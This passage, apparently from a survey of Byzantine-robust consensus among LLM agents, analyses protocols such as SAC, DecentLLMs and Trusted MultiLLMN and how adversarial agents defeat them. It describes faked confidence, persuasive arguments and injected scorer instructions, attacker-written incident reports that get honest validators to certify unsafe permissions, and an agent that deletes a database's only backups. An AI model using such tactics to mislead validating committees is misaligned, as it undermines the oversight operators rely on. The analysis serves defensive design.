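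A network of n nodes can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and a fully connected network reaches that maximum. For seven agents the maximum is 4, which gives the following limits.

| Condition | What it ensures | Largest F for seven fully connected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network is (F + 1)-robust (SAC) | A minimum score for the answers a reliable agent keeps | 3 |
| Network without Byzantine nodes is (F + 1)-robust | Honest numbers converge despite equivocation | 2 |
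| Whole network is (2F + 1)-robust | The same, without knowing which nodes are Byzantine | 1 |

The middle row repeats the classical one-third bound. SAC's higher limit doesn't contradict it, because guaranteeing a minimum score for retained answers is much weaker than guaranteeing convergence. Without equivocation, the theorems of LeBlanc and colleagues also allow three faulty nodes among seven in a fully connected network. For networks in general, though, LeBlanc and colleagues prove that (F + 1)-robustness is necessary under the F-local model but not sufficient. They construct 2F-robust networks whose nodes still fail to agree.

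### Tests against false confidence

The researchers compared SAC with CP-WBFT, in which agents with higher confidence win. Their adversary claimed a confidence of 1.0 whenever CP-WBFT required a confidence score. Most tests ran for six rounds with F = 3 and seven agents: four on a strong model, two on a weak one and one adversary. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after the exchange in the fully connected network.

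| Questions | Number of questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, difficulty level 4 | 100 | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Commonsense170k | 30 | GPT-5 | 85% → 13% | 83% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 (inferred) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 30 (inferred) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

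AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students. The paper reports using both sets in full but doesn't give their size. Its percentages for majority votes are all consistent with 30 questions. The HMMT test had three adversaries and no weak agents. With so few questions, the 93% under SAC is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 99%, and the 10% under CP-WBFT with a true rate of about 2% to 27%. The difference between the protocols is still far too large to be due to chance.

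SAC also outperformed CP-WBFT on the full test sets of five commonsense benchmarks. Strong agents using Qwen3-4B started at 53% and rose to 56% under SAC but fell to 38% under CP-WBFT. On MATH-500, the weak agents also improved, from about 43% to between 55% and 60% depending on the network.

These results confirm that a protocol shouldn't let agents set their own weight, but they are weaker evidence of how good SAC is. The attack exploits a known weakness of CP-WBFT, and the comparison covers only the version of CP-WBFT that uses stated confidence, not the one that uses a probe. SAC ignores stated confidence, so the same adversary had one fewer way to attack it.

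The attack that remained was feeble. In each round, the adversary sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to a different question. Such an answer is usually wrong, often absurdly so, and a capable model should easily give it a low score. The adversary did not adapt to the scores, send different answers to different neighbours or coordinate with other adversaries. The researchers list this single type of behavior and the small groups of seven or nine agents among the study's limitations.

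Even this adversary harmed the GPT-5.6 Sol group. Before any exchange, all four strong agents had every answer right, so a majority vote among the seven would always have been right. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right 93% of the time. The figures are consistent with all four agents giving up the right answer on the same two questions. On this test the group would have done better by voting at once, though no outside observer could have known in advance that the strong agents' first answers were all right. The paper does not report the accuracy of a vote over first answers on the other tests, where the exchange may have helped.

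On AIME 2025, the strong agents lost between 5 and 10 percentage points under SAC, depending on the network, while the weak agents gained between 3 and 15. The strong agents' drop from 78% to 68% in one network is not negligible, even allowing for the small sample, though the researchers describe the damage to strong agents as minor.

The result also depends on the number of rounds, which the final figures don't show. On the 30 commonsense questions in the fully connected network, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 83% to 67% after the first round, then went to 80%, 73%, 77%, 70% and back to 83%. In the other two networks, accuracy was also lower after odd-numbered rounds. If the researchers had stopped after five rounds, they would have reported a loss of about 13 points instead of none. In the first round, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 75% to 83% while the strong agents' fell, so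 some strong and weak agents may have swapped answers. This can happen when agents revise at the same time, as in the number game. Accuracy alternates in a similar way on RTE, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, so the small sample can't explain all of the alternation.

In further tests on 30 of the MATH problems, the researchers replaced the weak agents with adversaries one at a time. With three adversaries among seven agents, the majority of the honest agents was right on 83–93% of questions. In groups of nine with one adversary, it was right on 87–90%. SAC's results varied little across the several network designs these groups used. But in a 4-robust network of seven, every agent has at least four of the other six as neighbours, so all the designs were close to fully connected. SAC's performance in a sparse network, where the theory of robustness would matter most,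 is still unknown.

### An answer that fools the scorer

The guarantee for reliable agents is about scores, and an adversary may be able to mislead the language model that assigns them. Suppose agent 7 supports its answer of 40 with a persuasive argument, and agent 1 scores the answer 0.9 instead of 0.1. The filter keeps the answer because it only drops those that score below the receiver's own, which agent 1 scored 0.8. The guarantee still holds, since 0.9 is higher than any reliable agent's score. Agent 1 then sees 40 at the top of its list, with an instruction to prefer high-scoring answers.

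Raising F wouldn't help. The filter could drop more answers, but only the lowest-scoring ones, and the adversary's answer is at the top. SAC can't also trim the highest scores, as a numerical filter does, because that would remove the best answers along with the most deceptive ones.

The adversary is now in much the same position as a CP-WBFT agent that claims full confidence, except that it has to persuade each receiver to give it a high score. This is an improvement, because making a persuasive argument is harder than reporting a confidence of 1.00, and some receivers may not be persuaded. The size of the improvement depends on how well models judge arguments from an adversary that is trying to deceive them. The experiments didn't test this, because their agents exchanged only bare answers, such as "12", without any reasoning.

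Exchanging only bare answers may be a good defence. An adversary that can send only a number relies on the receiver making the same mistake. With free text, it could also argue for its answer or try to slip in an instruction to the scorer, such as a request to rate the answer 1.0. Fixed code could prevent this by rejecting any message that isn't a number or one of the permitted options. But the agents would then lose each other's reasoning, which can help a model notice its own mistake, and many tasks, such as planning or writing software, have no answer short enough to send this way.

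SAC's anchor offers less protection than the word implies, because SAC compares each neighbour's answer with the agent's current answer, not its first one. In the opinion model that Abedini and colleagues used, only an anchor to the first answer limits how far an adversary can move a group. SAC's scoring prompt may partly make up for this, because it instructs the model to solve the problem afresh in every round. But the fresh attempt isn't fully independent, because the prompt also contains the answer to be judged.

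Once an agent has adopted a false answer, the anchor can help the adversary. Suppose agent 1 now believes the answer is 40 and scores it 0.9. It scores 18 at 0.5, 20 at 0.4, and each of the three remaining copies of 12 at 0.3. All five score below its own answer, and the filter drops the lowest three, which are the copies of the right answer. Agent 1 then revises its answer after reading only 18, 20 and 40.

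The researchers describe the same problem arising without persuasion. In their limitations section, they write that an overconfident faulty agent may give reliable neighbours' correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own wrong answer. They also call faulty agents "temporary" Byzantine agents, because the exchange can make them reliable. Persuasion can instead make reliable agents faulty. If a single adversary persuades two reliable agents, the group has three faulty agents, the most that a fully connected group with F = 3 can tolerate, and an honest mistake by one more agent exceeds that limit.

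## Blockchain committees and leaderless selection of answers

SAC leaves every agent with its own answer, so a user who needs a single answer still has to choose among them. Some systems use consensus protocols to make that choice. In a leader-based system, one agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. In a leaderless system, several agents propose answers at once and a committee scores them all. The systems described here record the outcome on a blockchain, a shared log in which every entry, or block, contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

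### One agent proposes, the others vote

BlockAgents (Chen et al., 2024) divides its agents into workers, who answer the question, and evaluators, who judge the answers. Jo and Park (2025) describe the procedure in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Each evaluator tries to build a block containing its assessments and the resulting rewards, and the first to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader. The evaluators then debate the leader's block over several rounds. If a majority votes for the block, it joins the chain. If no majority forms within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader.

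Trusted MultiLLMN gives some models more voting power than others. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, set out these steps:

1. The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader. It writes an answer and sends it to the other voting models, its followers.
2. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it considers its own answer better and 1 otherwise.
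3. If the votes of 1, together with the leader's own vote, carry more than two thirds of the total weight, the leader turns them into a threshold signature, a joint signature that requires a minimum number of signers.
4. The followers check this signature and confirm. If the confirmations also carry more than two thirds of the weight, the answer goes into a block.

A follower can vote 1 without thinking the leader's answer is true, because the vote means only that the follower doesn't think its own answer is better.

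A model's weight is αA + βB, where A is its share of the group's total score for answer quality, B is its share of the total score for trustworthiness, and α + β = 1. To get starting values for A, Luo and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to rate ten models. The average ratings ranged from 77.6 for SparkDesk V4.0 to 88.7 for Qwen 2.5. Standardisation turned this 11-point difference into quality weights of 0.027 for SparkDesk and 0.206 for Qwen, which is nearly eight times as large.

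With unequal weights, the one-third limit has to apply to weight instead of the number of agents. The correctness proof assumes at most f Byzantine nodes among 3f + 1 but counts them as if all had equal votes. Suppose all ten models vote, α and β are both 0.5, and all the models are equally trusted. The three models with the highest ratings hold 41% of the weight. If those three were Byzantine, they could block every decision, although the classical bound allows three Byzantine nodes among ten. The four models with the lowest ratings hold 29%, so the group could tolerate all four being Byzantine.

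The leader also sets the weights. After each round, it may revise the other models' quality and trust scores, and the procedure has no step for followers to check the new scores. A Byzantine leader could therefore give most of the weight to itself and its accomplices. Requiring a fixed number of signers for the threshold signature would limit this, but the outcome would then depend on the number of signers as well as their weight.

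### When the leader is the attacker

A Byzantine leader can waste time by proposing answers that nobody accepts, since each failed attempt requires another set of slow model calls. If three of ten agents are Byzantine and the group draws its leaders at random without repetition, the chance that the first three are all Byzantine is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or about 0.8%. An attacker that can influence who leads, or target the leaders, can cause more delay.

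Luo and colleagues are unclear about what happens after a failure. In their algorithm, a leader that misses the two-thirds threshold ends the attempt. If the system detects that the leader is malicious, it advises the user to ask a model on another device. Their proof of liveness instead has the same leader try again after a longer wait, which helps if the network was slow but not if the leader is Byzantine. The proof then gives the probability of success within k attempts as

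1 − (f/(3f + 1))^k.

This formula would fit a group that draws a new leader at random for each attempt and fails only when it draws a Byzantine one. For f = 3, the group would then succeed within three attempts 97.3% of the time. But an honest leader can also fail if too many followers prefer their own answers.

Replacing leaders doesn't help if a Byzantine leader wins the vote. These systems use language models instead of a mechanical test to judge the proposal, so a persuasive false answer may pass on the first attempt. BlockAgents also gives its leader several rounds of debate to win over the evaluators. Kraidia and colleagues found that longer debates didn't reliably protect a group from a persuasive member.

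Even with an honest leader, the group may accept a mediocre answer. In an example by Jo and Park, seven agents have answers of different quality and the leader's is the fourth best. The three agents with worse answers vote for it, and the leader's own vote gives it a majority. In Trusted MultiLLMN, followers send their own answers to the leader along with their votes, but the group doesn't vote on those answers, even if they are better than the leader's.

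### What the leader-based systems measured

Luo and colleagues report that BlockAgents reduced the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy to less than 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks, which rely on hidden triggers, to less than 5%. They describe BlockAgents as protecting the training of models, whereas Jo and Park describe a system for coordinating agents that are already trained. Neither figure measures how often a leader can persuade the other agents to accept a false answer.

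For Trusted MultiLLMN, Luo and colleagues simulated votes among five models selected from the ten. They assumed a distribution of trust scores and did not measure whether the models behaved honestly. In the simulations, their protocol had higher "consensus security" than three others, including Castro and Liskov's. This is the probability that a proposal gets more than two thirds of the weight, so a false answer that everyone accepts raises it as much as a true one.

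Consensus security, as Luo and colleagues calculate it, can also rise when voting power is concentrated in fewer models. Suppose each of ten models votes yes with probability 0.5. With equal weights, a proposal needs seven votes and passes 17% of the time. If one model has all the weight, the proposal passes 50% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that more unequal trust weights increased consensus security, which they attribute to the greater influence of highly trusted models. But their formula shows greater security with more unequal weights whenever the average probability of a yes vote is below two thirds, whether or not the models with the most weight deserve it.

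Their latency formula, 2nT for n models, includes the time T that messages spend on each channel but not the time models need to write and compare answers. This omission matters for the example in the journal version, where a fleet of self-driving cars has to agree within milliseconds on how to avoid a pile-up.

Luo and colleagues also had volunteers rate the answers, and Trusted MultiLLMN scored higher than both a randomly chosen single model and a group without the consensus protocol. But the quality weights were based on earlier ratings by the same 15 volunteers on the same set of questions. The system had in effect learned which models these people liked, and their satisfaction doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

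### Scoring every answer at once

Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs (July 2025), has no leader. The user sends a question to all the workers, which answer in parallel without consulting one another. Each worker sends its answer to all the evaluators by Byzantine reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents equivocation by ensuring that honest recipients accept the same message. Every evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 20 on how well it avoids each of five faults: contradicting facts, inventing facts, departing from the instructions, departing from the context, and faulty logic.

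The evaluators exchange their marks by the same kind of broadcast, so all honest evaluators hold the same data. For each answer, fixed code combines the evaluators' lists of five marks into one, and the answer with the highest combined score wins. The evaluators send the winning answer to the user, who accepts the version that most of them send. They also record the question, answers, scores and signatures on the blockchain. Jo and Park assume a synchronous network and an honest majority in both groups.

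DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' marks with a geometric median, although *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* calls it a geometric mean. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' lists of marks, each treated as a point in five-dimensional space. A geometric mean multiplies n marks and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, and one Byzantine evaluator could veto any answer.

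Suppose there are five evaluators, one of them Byzantine, and each evaluator's marks for an answer are the same on all five criteria. The points then lie on a line, so the geometric median is the ordinary median. The table shows invented total scores out of 100.

| Answer | Four honest evaluators | Byzantine evaluator | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75, 80, 85, 90 | 0 | 66 | 80 |
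| False | 55, 60, 60, 65 | 100 | 68 | 60 |
| The same false answer after persuading two honest evaluators | 90, 95, 60, 65 | 100 | 82 | 90 |

In the first two rows, all four honest evaluators prefer the right answer, but the Byzantine evaluator's scores are extreme enough that the false answer wins when the scores are averaged. Using the geometric median instead gives the right answer.

There is a general limit on how far Byzantine evaluators can move a geometric median. Let n be the number of evaluators, f of them Byzantine. Suppose all the honest points lie within a distance r of some centre, and let d be the distance from that centre to the geometric median. Each honest point is at least d − r from the median and at most r from the centre. A Byzantine point can be closer to the median than to the centre by at most d. Since the median has the smallest total distance to all the points,

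(n − f)(d − r) − fd ≤ (n − f)r,

which gives

d ≤ 2(n − f)r / (n − 2f).

The median can move at most 2.7r from the centre with one Byzantine evaluator among five, and at most 16r with seven among fifteen. The protection therefore weakens as the Byzantine share approaches one half. It also weakens when honest evaluators disagree, because r is then larger. Jo and Park acknowledge this second weakness, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* also criticises it.

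### Seven Byzantine evaluators among fifteen

Jo and Park tested their system on questions from MMLU-Pro. The workers were small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. The eight honest evaluators were mostly stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, though newer models have since overtaken them. Jo and Park simulated Byzantine workers by inserting advertisements into ordinary answers and changing numbers at random. The Byzantine evaluators gave these answers full marks and all others zero.

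In one published example, ten workers answered a question and nine evaluators scored the answers. One worker and one evaluator were Byzantine. A correct answer won with a combined score of 88.2, compared with 28.5 for the Byzantine worker's answer. But a simple mean of the scores would have chosen the same answer.

The researchers then added more Byzantine evaluators to the eight honest ones. DecentLLMs, which uses the geometric median, chose the right answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators and the Byzantine worker's answer with seven. Calculations from the published scores show that the mean would have chosen correctly with up to five, only one fewer, because a score can't go below 0 or above 100. The ordinary median of the total scores would have chosen a right answer even with seven.

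The failure with seven Byzantine evaluators, even though the other eight were honest, probably comes from how a geometric median works. Every point pulls on the median with equal strength, however far away it is. Seven identical Byzantine points pull in the same direction with a combined strength of seven. The eight honest points lie in slightly different directions, so their combined pull may be less than seven, in which case the median settles on the Byzantine point. This can't happen with total scores, because they lie on a line, where eight honest scores always outweigh seven Byzantine ones. Jo and Park say that a geometric median tolerates up to ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ Byzantine inputs, which is seven for n = 15, but their assumptions about DecentLLMs allow only six.

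The same example shows how unreliable the honest evaluators were, even without an attacker's influence. A wrong answer from an honest worker received a combined score of 83.0, only 5.2 points below the winner's, while a right answer from another worker received 55.6. Four of the eight honest evaluators gave that wrong answer at least as many points as the winner.

On 100 questions, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50% for a majority vote. Jo and Park got the two voting figures by assuming that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote, not by running a leader-based system. With nine workers, this would be the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. The results suggest that the evaluators' ranking was useful, but a real leader might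 often propose a better answer. Jo and Park also didn't compare DecentLLMs with a vote among the workers' own answers, or with simply asking one of the evaluators, most of which were more capable than the workers.

DecentLLMs needs one round of communication among the evaluators and took about 221 seconds per question, however many Byzantine agents there were. The researchers simulated leader-based systems, assuming that every Byzantine agent became leader before any honest one did. Their delay grew almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents. Leaderless selection avoids that worst case, though the simulation doesn't show how often it would occur.

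### A false answer that most evaluators like

DecentLLMs uses language models only to write and score answers, and fixed code does the rest. If the assumptions about the network and the number of Byzantine agents hold, all honest evaluators choose the same answer, and no bad leader can delay them. The signatures also show which evaluator gave which score, so the group can later exclude unreliable evaluators. But the signatures don't show whether a score was deserved, and honest evaluators may sign a wrong decision.

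In the last row of the table above, the false answer has a higher median than the right one, 90 compared with 80, after only two honest evaluators were persuaded to raise their scores. Together with the Byzantine evaluator, those two form a majority of the five. The median protects the group only while the Byzantine and persuaded evaluators together are a minority. Without any Byzantine evaluators, persuading three honest ones would be enough to form a majority. The earlier bound on d still holds, but it limits the distance from the honest scores, which are now wrong.

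A single Byzantine worker can try to get a false answer selected, even if every other worker has the right one. DecentLLMs scores each answer separately and picks the highest-scoring one, so eight workers gain nothing by agreeing. An honest majority of workers therefore offers less protection than it would in a simple majority vote, where a single false answer would lose.

The format also gives a Byzantine worker room to argue against the other options as well as for its own, because workers explain their reasoning step by step before stating their choice, and each evaluator reads all the answers in a single prompt. Reliable broadcast ensures that every honest evaluator receives this text unchanged. Jo and Park didn't test such an attack. Their Byzantine answers contained obvious advertisements and altered numbers, and the honest evaluators in the example gave them no more than 39 points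 out of 100.

Jo and Park suggest having evaluators debate to bring their scores closer together when Byzantine answers might score highly. A debate might correct some mistakes, but it would also let Byzantine evaluators argue with honest ones, who in the current design score the answers alone. The scores could then converge in favor of the false answer.

### Later proposals and the lack of deployments

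In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a blockchain to assign tasks according to agents' reputation, abilities and workload. They tested this with GPT-4 agents in 50-round simulations. Reputation may help to find a good agent, but it doesn't show that a particular answer is correct.

Three of the BlockAgents researchers later worked on AgentChain, a question-answering system published in an IEEE journal in 2026 and listed in a survey from that year, *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*. Another 2026 survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, lists DAO-Agent, whose title refers to incentives verified by zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets someone check that a computation followed its rules without seeing the private data. It could in principle confirm that a score came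 from a particular model, but not that the model judged the answer correctly.

There seems to be no public account of a deployed system that selects answers with any of these protocols. Jo and Park mention, as future work, using them in an oracle that supplies outside information to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and can make payments automatically). They name getting consistent output from non-deterministic models as a key challenge. Even with consistent output, a contract could pay out because most evaluators believed a false answer.

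## Honest validators that sign a false decision

A committee can approve a harmful proposal even if none of its members is Byzantine. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) opens with an example in which an operator proposes giving a service account write access to a production system that it can already read. Several language-model validators examine the same request, system snapshot, policy and evidence. Each proves its identity, answers on time and signs a single vote. Enough of them vote yes that the system grants the write access, even though this breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system isolated from one another.

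A classical protocol would not detect this mistake, because the signatures are genuine, there are enough votes and nobody voted twice. He and Yu say that a protocol has the honest quorum problem if honest validators alone can supply the votes needed to certify an invalid proposal. Each wrong vote is an epistemic fault, because the validator followed the protocol but misjudged the proposal.

Misreading a single word can cause such a misjudgment. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) imagine a database agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup directory named "active", takes the name to mean that the backups in it are still being compiled, and deletes the contents, which are the database's only restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. A validator that misread the word in the same way would approve the deletion. A fixed rule protecting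 the directory would prevent it, but only if somebody had thought of the rule in advance.

### Two budgets for honest mistakes

He and Yu's model has N validators, at most f of which are Byzantine. Each validator endorses a proposal, rejects it or abstains. If q validators endorse the same proposal on the same evidence, their signed votes form a certificate and the system can act on the proposal. Honest validators never sign conflicting votes, a rule that fixed code can enforce.

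Honest mistakes have different effects depending on whether the proposal is valid, so the model has a budget for each case:

- The safety budget e limits how many honest validators endorse an invalid proposal. The probability that more than e of them do so is at most δ, a small number that the designer chooses.
- The liveness budget u limits how many honest endorsements are missing for a valid proposal. They may be missing because validators reject it, abstain, answer too late or describe it in a way that the code can't match with the other votes. The probability that more than u are missing is at most ε.

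Suppose a committee judges 1,000 invalid test proposals. At most two honest validators endorse 800 of them, exactly three endorse 160, and four or more endorse the remaining 40. With δ at 5%, the estimate of e is 3, because only 4% of the proposals get more than three honest endorsements. The designer has accepted the risk of such cases, so e, unlike f, isn't a worst-case limit.

The value of e depends on how many honest validators err on the same proposal, so an average error rate isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose each of nine honest validators wrongly endorses 10% of invalid proposals. If no two of them ever err on the same proposal, e is 1. If they always err together, all nine endorse one invalid proposal in ten, and e is 9 at the same δ.

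### Three conditions on the vote threshold

A simple count of votes gives the conditions that q must meet.

An invalid proposal can collect f votes from Byzantine validators and up to e from honest ones. To keep it from getting a certificate, the threshold must be higher than their sum:

q > f + e.

As before, agreement requires any two quorums, which share at least 2q − N members, to have an honest member in common:

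2q − N > f.

This condition doesn't contain e, because a mistaken validator still votes only once.

For liveness, a valid proposal must be able to succeed even if all f Byzantine validators withhold their votes and u honest votes are missing:

q ≤ N − f − u.

These are the same conditions that He and Yu prove in their theorems. The highest threshold that liveness allows is N − f − u. Substituting this for q in the other two conditions gives the size the committee needs:

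N > 2f + e + u and N > 3f + 2u.

If the budgets are whole numbers, a suitable threshold exists exactly when both inequalities hold. If e and u are zero, the inequalities reduce to the classical N > 3f. The budget u counts twice in the second inequality because each missing vote lowers the achievable quorum size by one, and so lowers the overlap between two quorums by two.

With ten validators, f = 1 and u = 2, liveness allows a threshold of at most 7, and agreement requires at least 6. The table shows what happens as e grows.

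| Safety budget e | Threshold needed for validity | Thresholds that meet all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 5 | 6 or 7 |
| 4 | at least 6 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | at least 7 | 7 |
| 6 | at least 8 | none |

Up to e = 4, honest mistakes don't restrict the choice of threshold, because agreement already requires six votes. At e = 6, an invalid proposal can receive seven votes, which is also the most a valid proposal is guaranteed, so no threshold can separate the two.

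An eleventh validator would make a threshold of 8 possible if it did not increase e or u. But if the new validator is as easily misled as the others, e rises to 7, the threshold has to be at least 9, and the committee is no better off.

Separate budgets can still reduce the number of validators needed. With f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, eight are enough, whereas counting the three mistaken validators as Byzantine would require thirteen. If each Byzantine agent persuades k honest ones, and these count towards both e and u, the second inequality becomes the earlier formula for persuaded agents, N > (3 + 2k)f, and the first holds automatically.

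Agreement is certain as long as the assumptions about Byzantine validators hold. Validity and liveness also depend on the committee staying within both its budgets, which has a probability of at least 90% when δ and ε are both 5%.

### Why votes alone can't establish the truth

The validity condition depends on an estimate of how honest validators err. He and Yu prove that no voting rule can guarantee valid decisions without such an estimate.

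Suppose a rule decides only from information available to the protocol, namely who voted, how they voted, and which proposal and evidence they were voting on. The rule must accept some record of votes, or it would never approve anything. Two different situations can produce the same accepted record. In both, the evidence describes the affected system as an unused test system. The description is correct in the first situation, but in the second it is out of date and the system now holds customer data. The validators read the same evidence and cast the same votes, so the rule approves the change in both situations, even though approval is wrong in the second.

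The argument resembles the one about three generals. Unlike adding loyal generals, though, adding validators would not help, because each would read the same outdated description.

He and Yu also show that if nothing restricts how honest validators may err, they may all endorse the invalid proposal every time, and the rule then fails with certainty. Such failures needn't be likely, and voting can still help. A committee whose members rarely make the same mistake will rarely approve anything invalid, but no one can tell from the votes alone whether a committee is like this. The theorem isn't deep, since a rule with no access to the truth can't guarantee a true result. It is useful because it covers so many designs, including those that weight the votes, require unanimity or add signatures.

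*SoK*, the survey of economic infrastructure for agents, contains a similar result about payments. A contract holds a client's money until an evaluator approves the work. If the record of the approval doesn't identify the exact content delivered, the same record can accompany good or bad work, so nobody can tell from it whether the approval was justified. A proof that anyone can check against the delivered content would show whether the work has the property the proof covers.

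A guarantee of validity therefore needs some grounding outside the votes. He and Yu list four kinds:

- a deterministic test, such as a program that works out whether a policy gives an account write access to production
- a trusted verifier
- independent evidence that rules out the invalid interpretation
- a limit on how many honest validators will endorse an invalid proposal, which is the budget e

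The budget is the weakest of the four because it provides no information about the proposal and only limits how often the committee goes wrong. They also differ in how well they resist persuasion. A program that computes permissions is unaffected by any argument in the request. A trusted verifier may be a person or another language model, and either can be persuaded. Evidence helps only if the attacker can't write or alter it.

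### When the attacker writes the evidence

The validators in He and Yu's design each receive their own package of material and vote without a debate, so a Byzantine validator can't argue with the others. Any persuasion has to come through the proposal or the evidence. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the evidence includes the proposing agent's stated reasons, its observations and the output of its tools. Cryptographic signatures protect this record from later changes but don't make it accurate. All the validators read the same text, so one persuasive passage can mislead many of them at once.

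Suppose tests on routine requests gave e = 3, and the committee of ten uses a threshold of 7. An attacker then writes an incident report that makes an unsafe permission look like an urgent repair, and it persuades six of the nine honest validators. Their six votes and the one Byzantine validator's vote are enough to certify the proposal. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because the tests included no reports like this one and so gave too low a value for e.

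Debate experiments suggest that such numbers are possible. At the average rates that Abedini and colleagues measured, one attacker would convert about three of nine honest validators in a fully connected group, and about six if it were at the hub of a star network. The committee of ten has a working threshold for e = 3 but none for e = 6. Isolated validators may be harder to persuade than agents in a ten-round debate, but these rates are averages, and a budget has to cover nearly all cases.

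He and Yu concede that an adversary who selects tasks after learning about the validators' models or prompts can invalidate a guarantee based on an average workload. They also discuss attackers who influence honest validators directly, for example through instructions hidden in the material. They propose either a value of e that holds for everything the adversary could do, or a larger f that includes the influenced validators.

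Both remedies need a number that tests can't fully determine. Testing finds texts that mislead the committee, which shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a better attacker may find a text that does more damage. The attacker that Ju and colleagues trained did far more damage than a prompted one, so a budget based only on the prompted attacker would probably have been far too low.

Attackers can also submit a proposal repeatedly. Suppose e is accurate for a single proposal at δ = 5%, and the attacker submits 20 differently worded versions. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one version exceeds the budget is 64%. Limiting resubmissions would help, but an attacker with access to the same models could test the versions privately and submit only the most persuasive one.

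He and Yu want the system to check every request before the validators see it. The request must belong to a type that the calibration covered, the models and tools must be the same versions as in the calibration, and the calibration, which typically lasts 30 days, must not have expired. These checks would stop an unfamiliar kind of request, but not a familiar one with a misleading justification.

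Persuasion can also block valid proposals. With ten validators, one of them Byzantine, and a threshold of 7, an attacker has to persuade six honest validators to get an invalid proposal approved, but only three to block a valid one. With a threshold of 6, the numbers are five and four. With N validators, f of them Byzantine, and a threshold of q, approval takes q − f persuaded validators and blocking takes N − f − q + 1. These add up to N − 2f + 1, so changing the threshold can only make one attack harder by making the other easier.

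### Limiting how far each agent can move

*SoK* models persuasion differently. The budgets count how many agents go wrong, without asking how far each one moves. *SoK* instead assumes that a message may influence every agent, but can shift each one's report by only a limited amount. If v is the value an agent would truthfully report and m is the message it reads, its report is

b = v + δ(m), where δ(m) lies between −δ and δ.

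Here δ is the largest possible shift, not the probability in the definition of e. The facts stay the same, so the model covers only the effect of wording.

The main application is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two bidders value an item at 100 and 92, and messages can shift each bid by up to δ = 5. An attacker who lowers the first bid to 95 and raises the second to 97 makes the wrong bidder win, which reduces total value by 8. The loss can never exceed 2δ, which is 10 here, because the winner bids at least as much as the bidder who should have won, and each bid is within δ of the bidder's true value.

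A seller can profit without changing the winner. If its sales talk raises both bids by 5, the first bidder still wins but pays 97 instead of 92. Someone who sees only the bids can't detect this, since two bidders with true values of 105 and 97 would have bid the same amounts. Signing the bids and running the auction correctly wouldn't reveal it either.

The two models can be combined if validators vote by scoring a proposal. Suppose a validator endorses any proposal that it scores at 70 or more, and nine honest validators would give an unsafe change 30, 35, 42, 48, 55, 61, 66, 67 and 69. If wording can raise a score by at most 5 points, only the last three validators can be won over, so e is 3. If it can raise a score by 10 points, e is 4. Even a small shift is dangerous when many validators score a proposal just below the cutoff.

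*SoK* assumes the limit δ rather than measuring it. In the debates described earlier, many agents gave up a right answer altogether, which suggests that the shift can sometimes cover most of the scale, in which case the model would offer little protection.

*SoK* also describes conditions under which wording has no effect. Each agent commits in advance to a deterministic rule, forms its own valuation before it reads the message, and receives only a standard summary of the facts, which must be the same for any two messages that state the same facts. For the permission change, this could be a form that lists the account, the system, the requested access and its duration, with no field for a justification.

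Such a form would keep out rhetoric, but an attacker could still enter a false description of the system, which the model excludes by holding the facts fixed. If a language model fills in the form from a longer text, the attacker can try to mislead that language model instead. Some decisions also depend on the justification. For example, opening a firewall may be reasonable in one emergency and reckless in another.

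### When two answers count as the same

Votes can be counted together only if they support the same answer, so a protocol needs a rule for deciding when differently worded answers are equivalent. He and Yu assume a deterministic function that converts equivalent proposals to one standard form. In their example, two models write policies that grant the same access to a storage folder but list the fields in a different order. Code that compares the raw text splits the votes between the two policies, which increases u. Code that parses the policies and sorts their fields avoids this.

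Treating different proposals as equivalent is more dangerous. One validator may read a wildcard in a policy as covering all subfolders, while another reads it more narrowly. If the code merges their votes, it certifies a permission that some of them never meant to approve. He and Yu therefore require either a standard form that reflects the policy's actual effect or the same parser for every validator.

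No parser can do this for ordinary prose. The protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* first groups answers by verdict, such as "support" or "insufficient evidence". It then compares the embeddings of the explanations and looks for a large enough set within about 37 degrees of a central answer. But honest agents' explanations of the same verdict varied so much that a tenth were more than 57 degrees from the centre. Attacks that kept the verdict and corrupted only the reasoning were typically 33 to 49 degrees away, so any angle wide enough for the honest explanations would admit most of the attacks. A simple comparison of wording detected the attacks better than the embeddings. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest answers by a factor of twenty.

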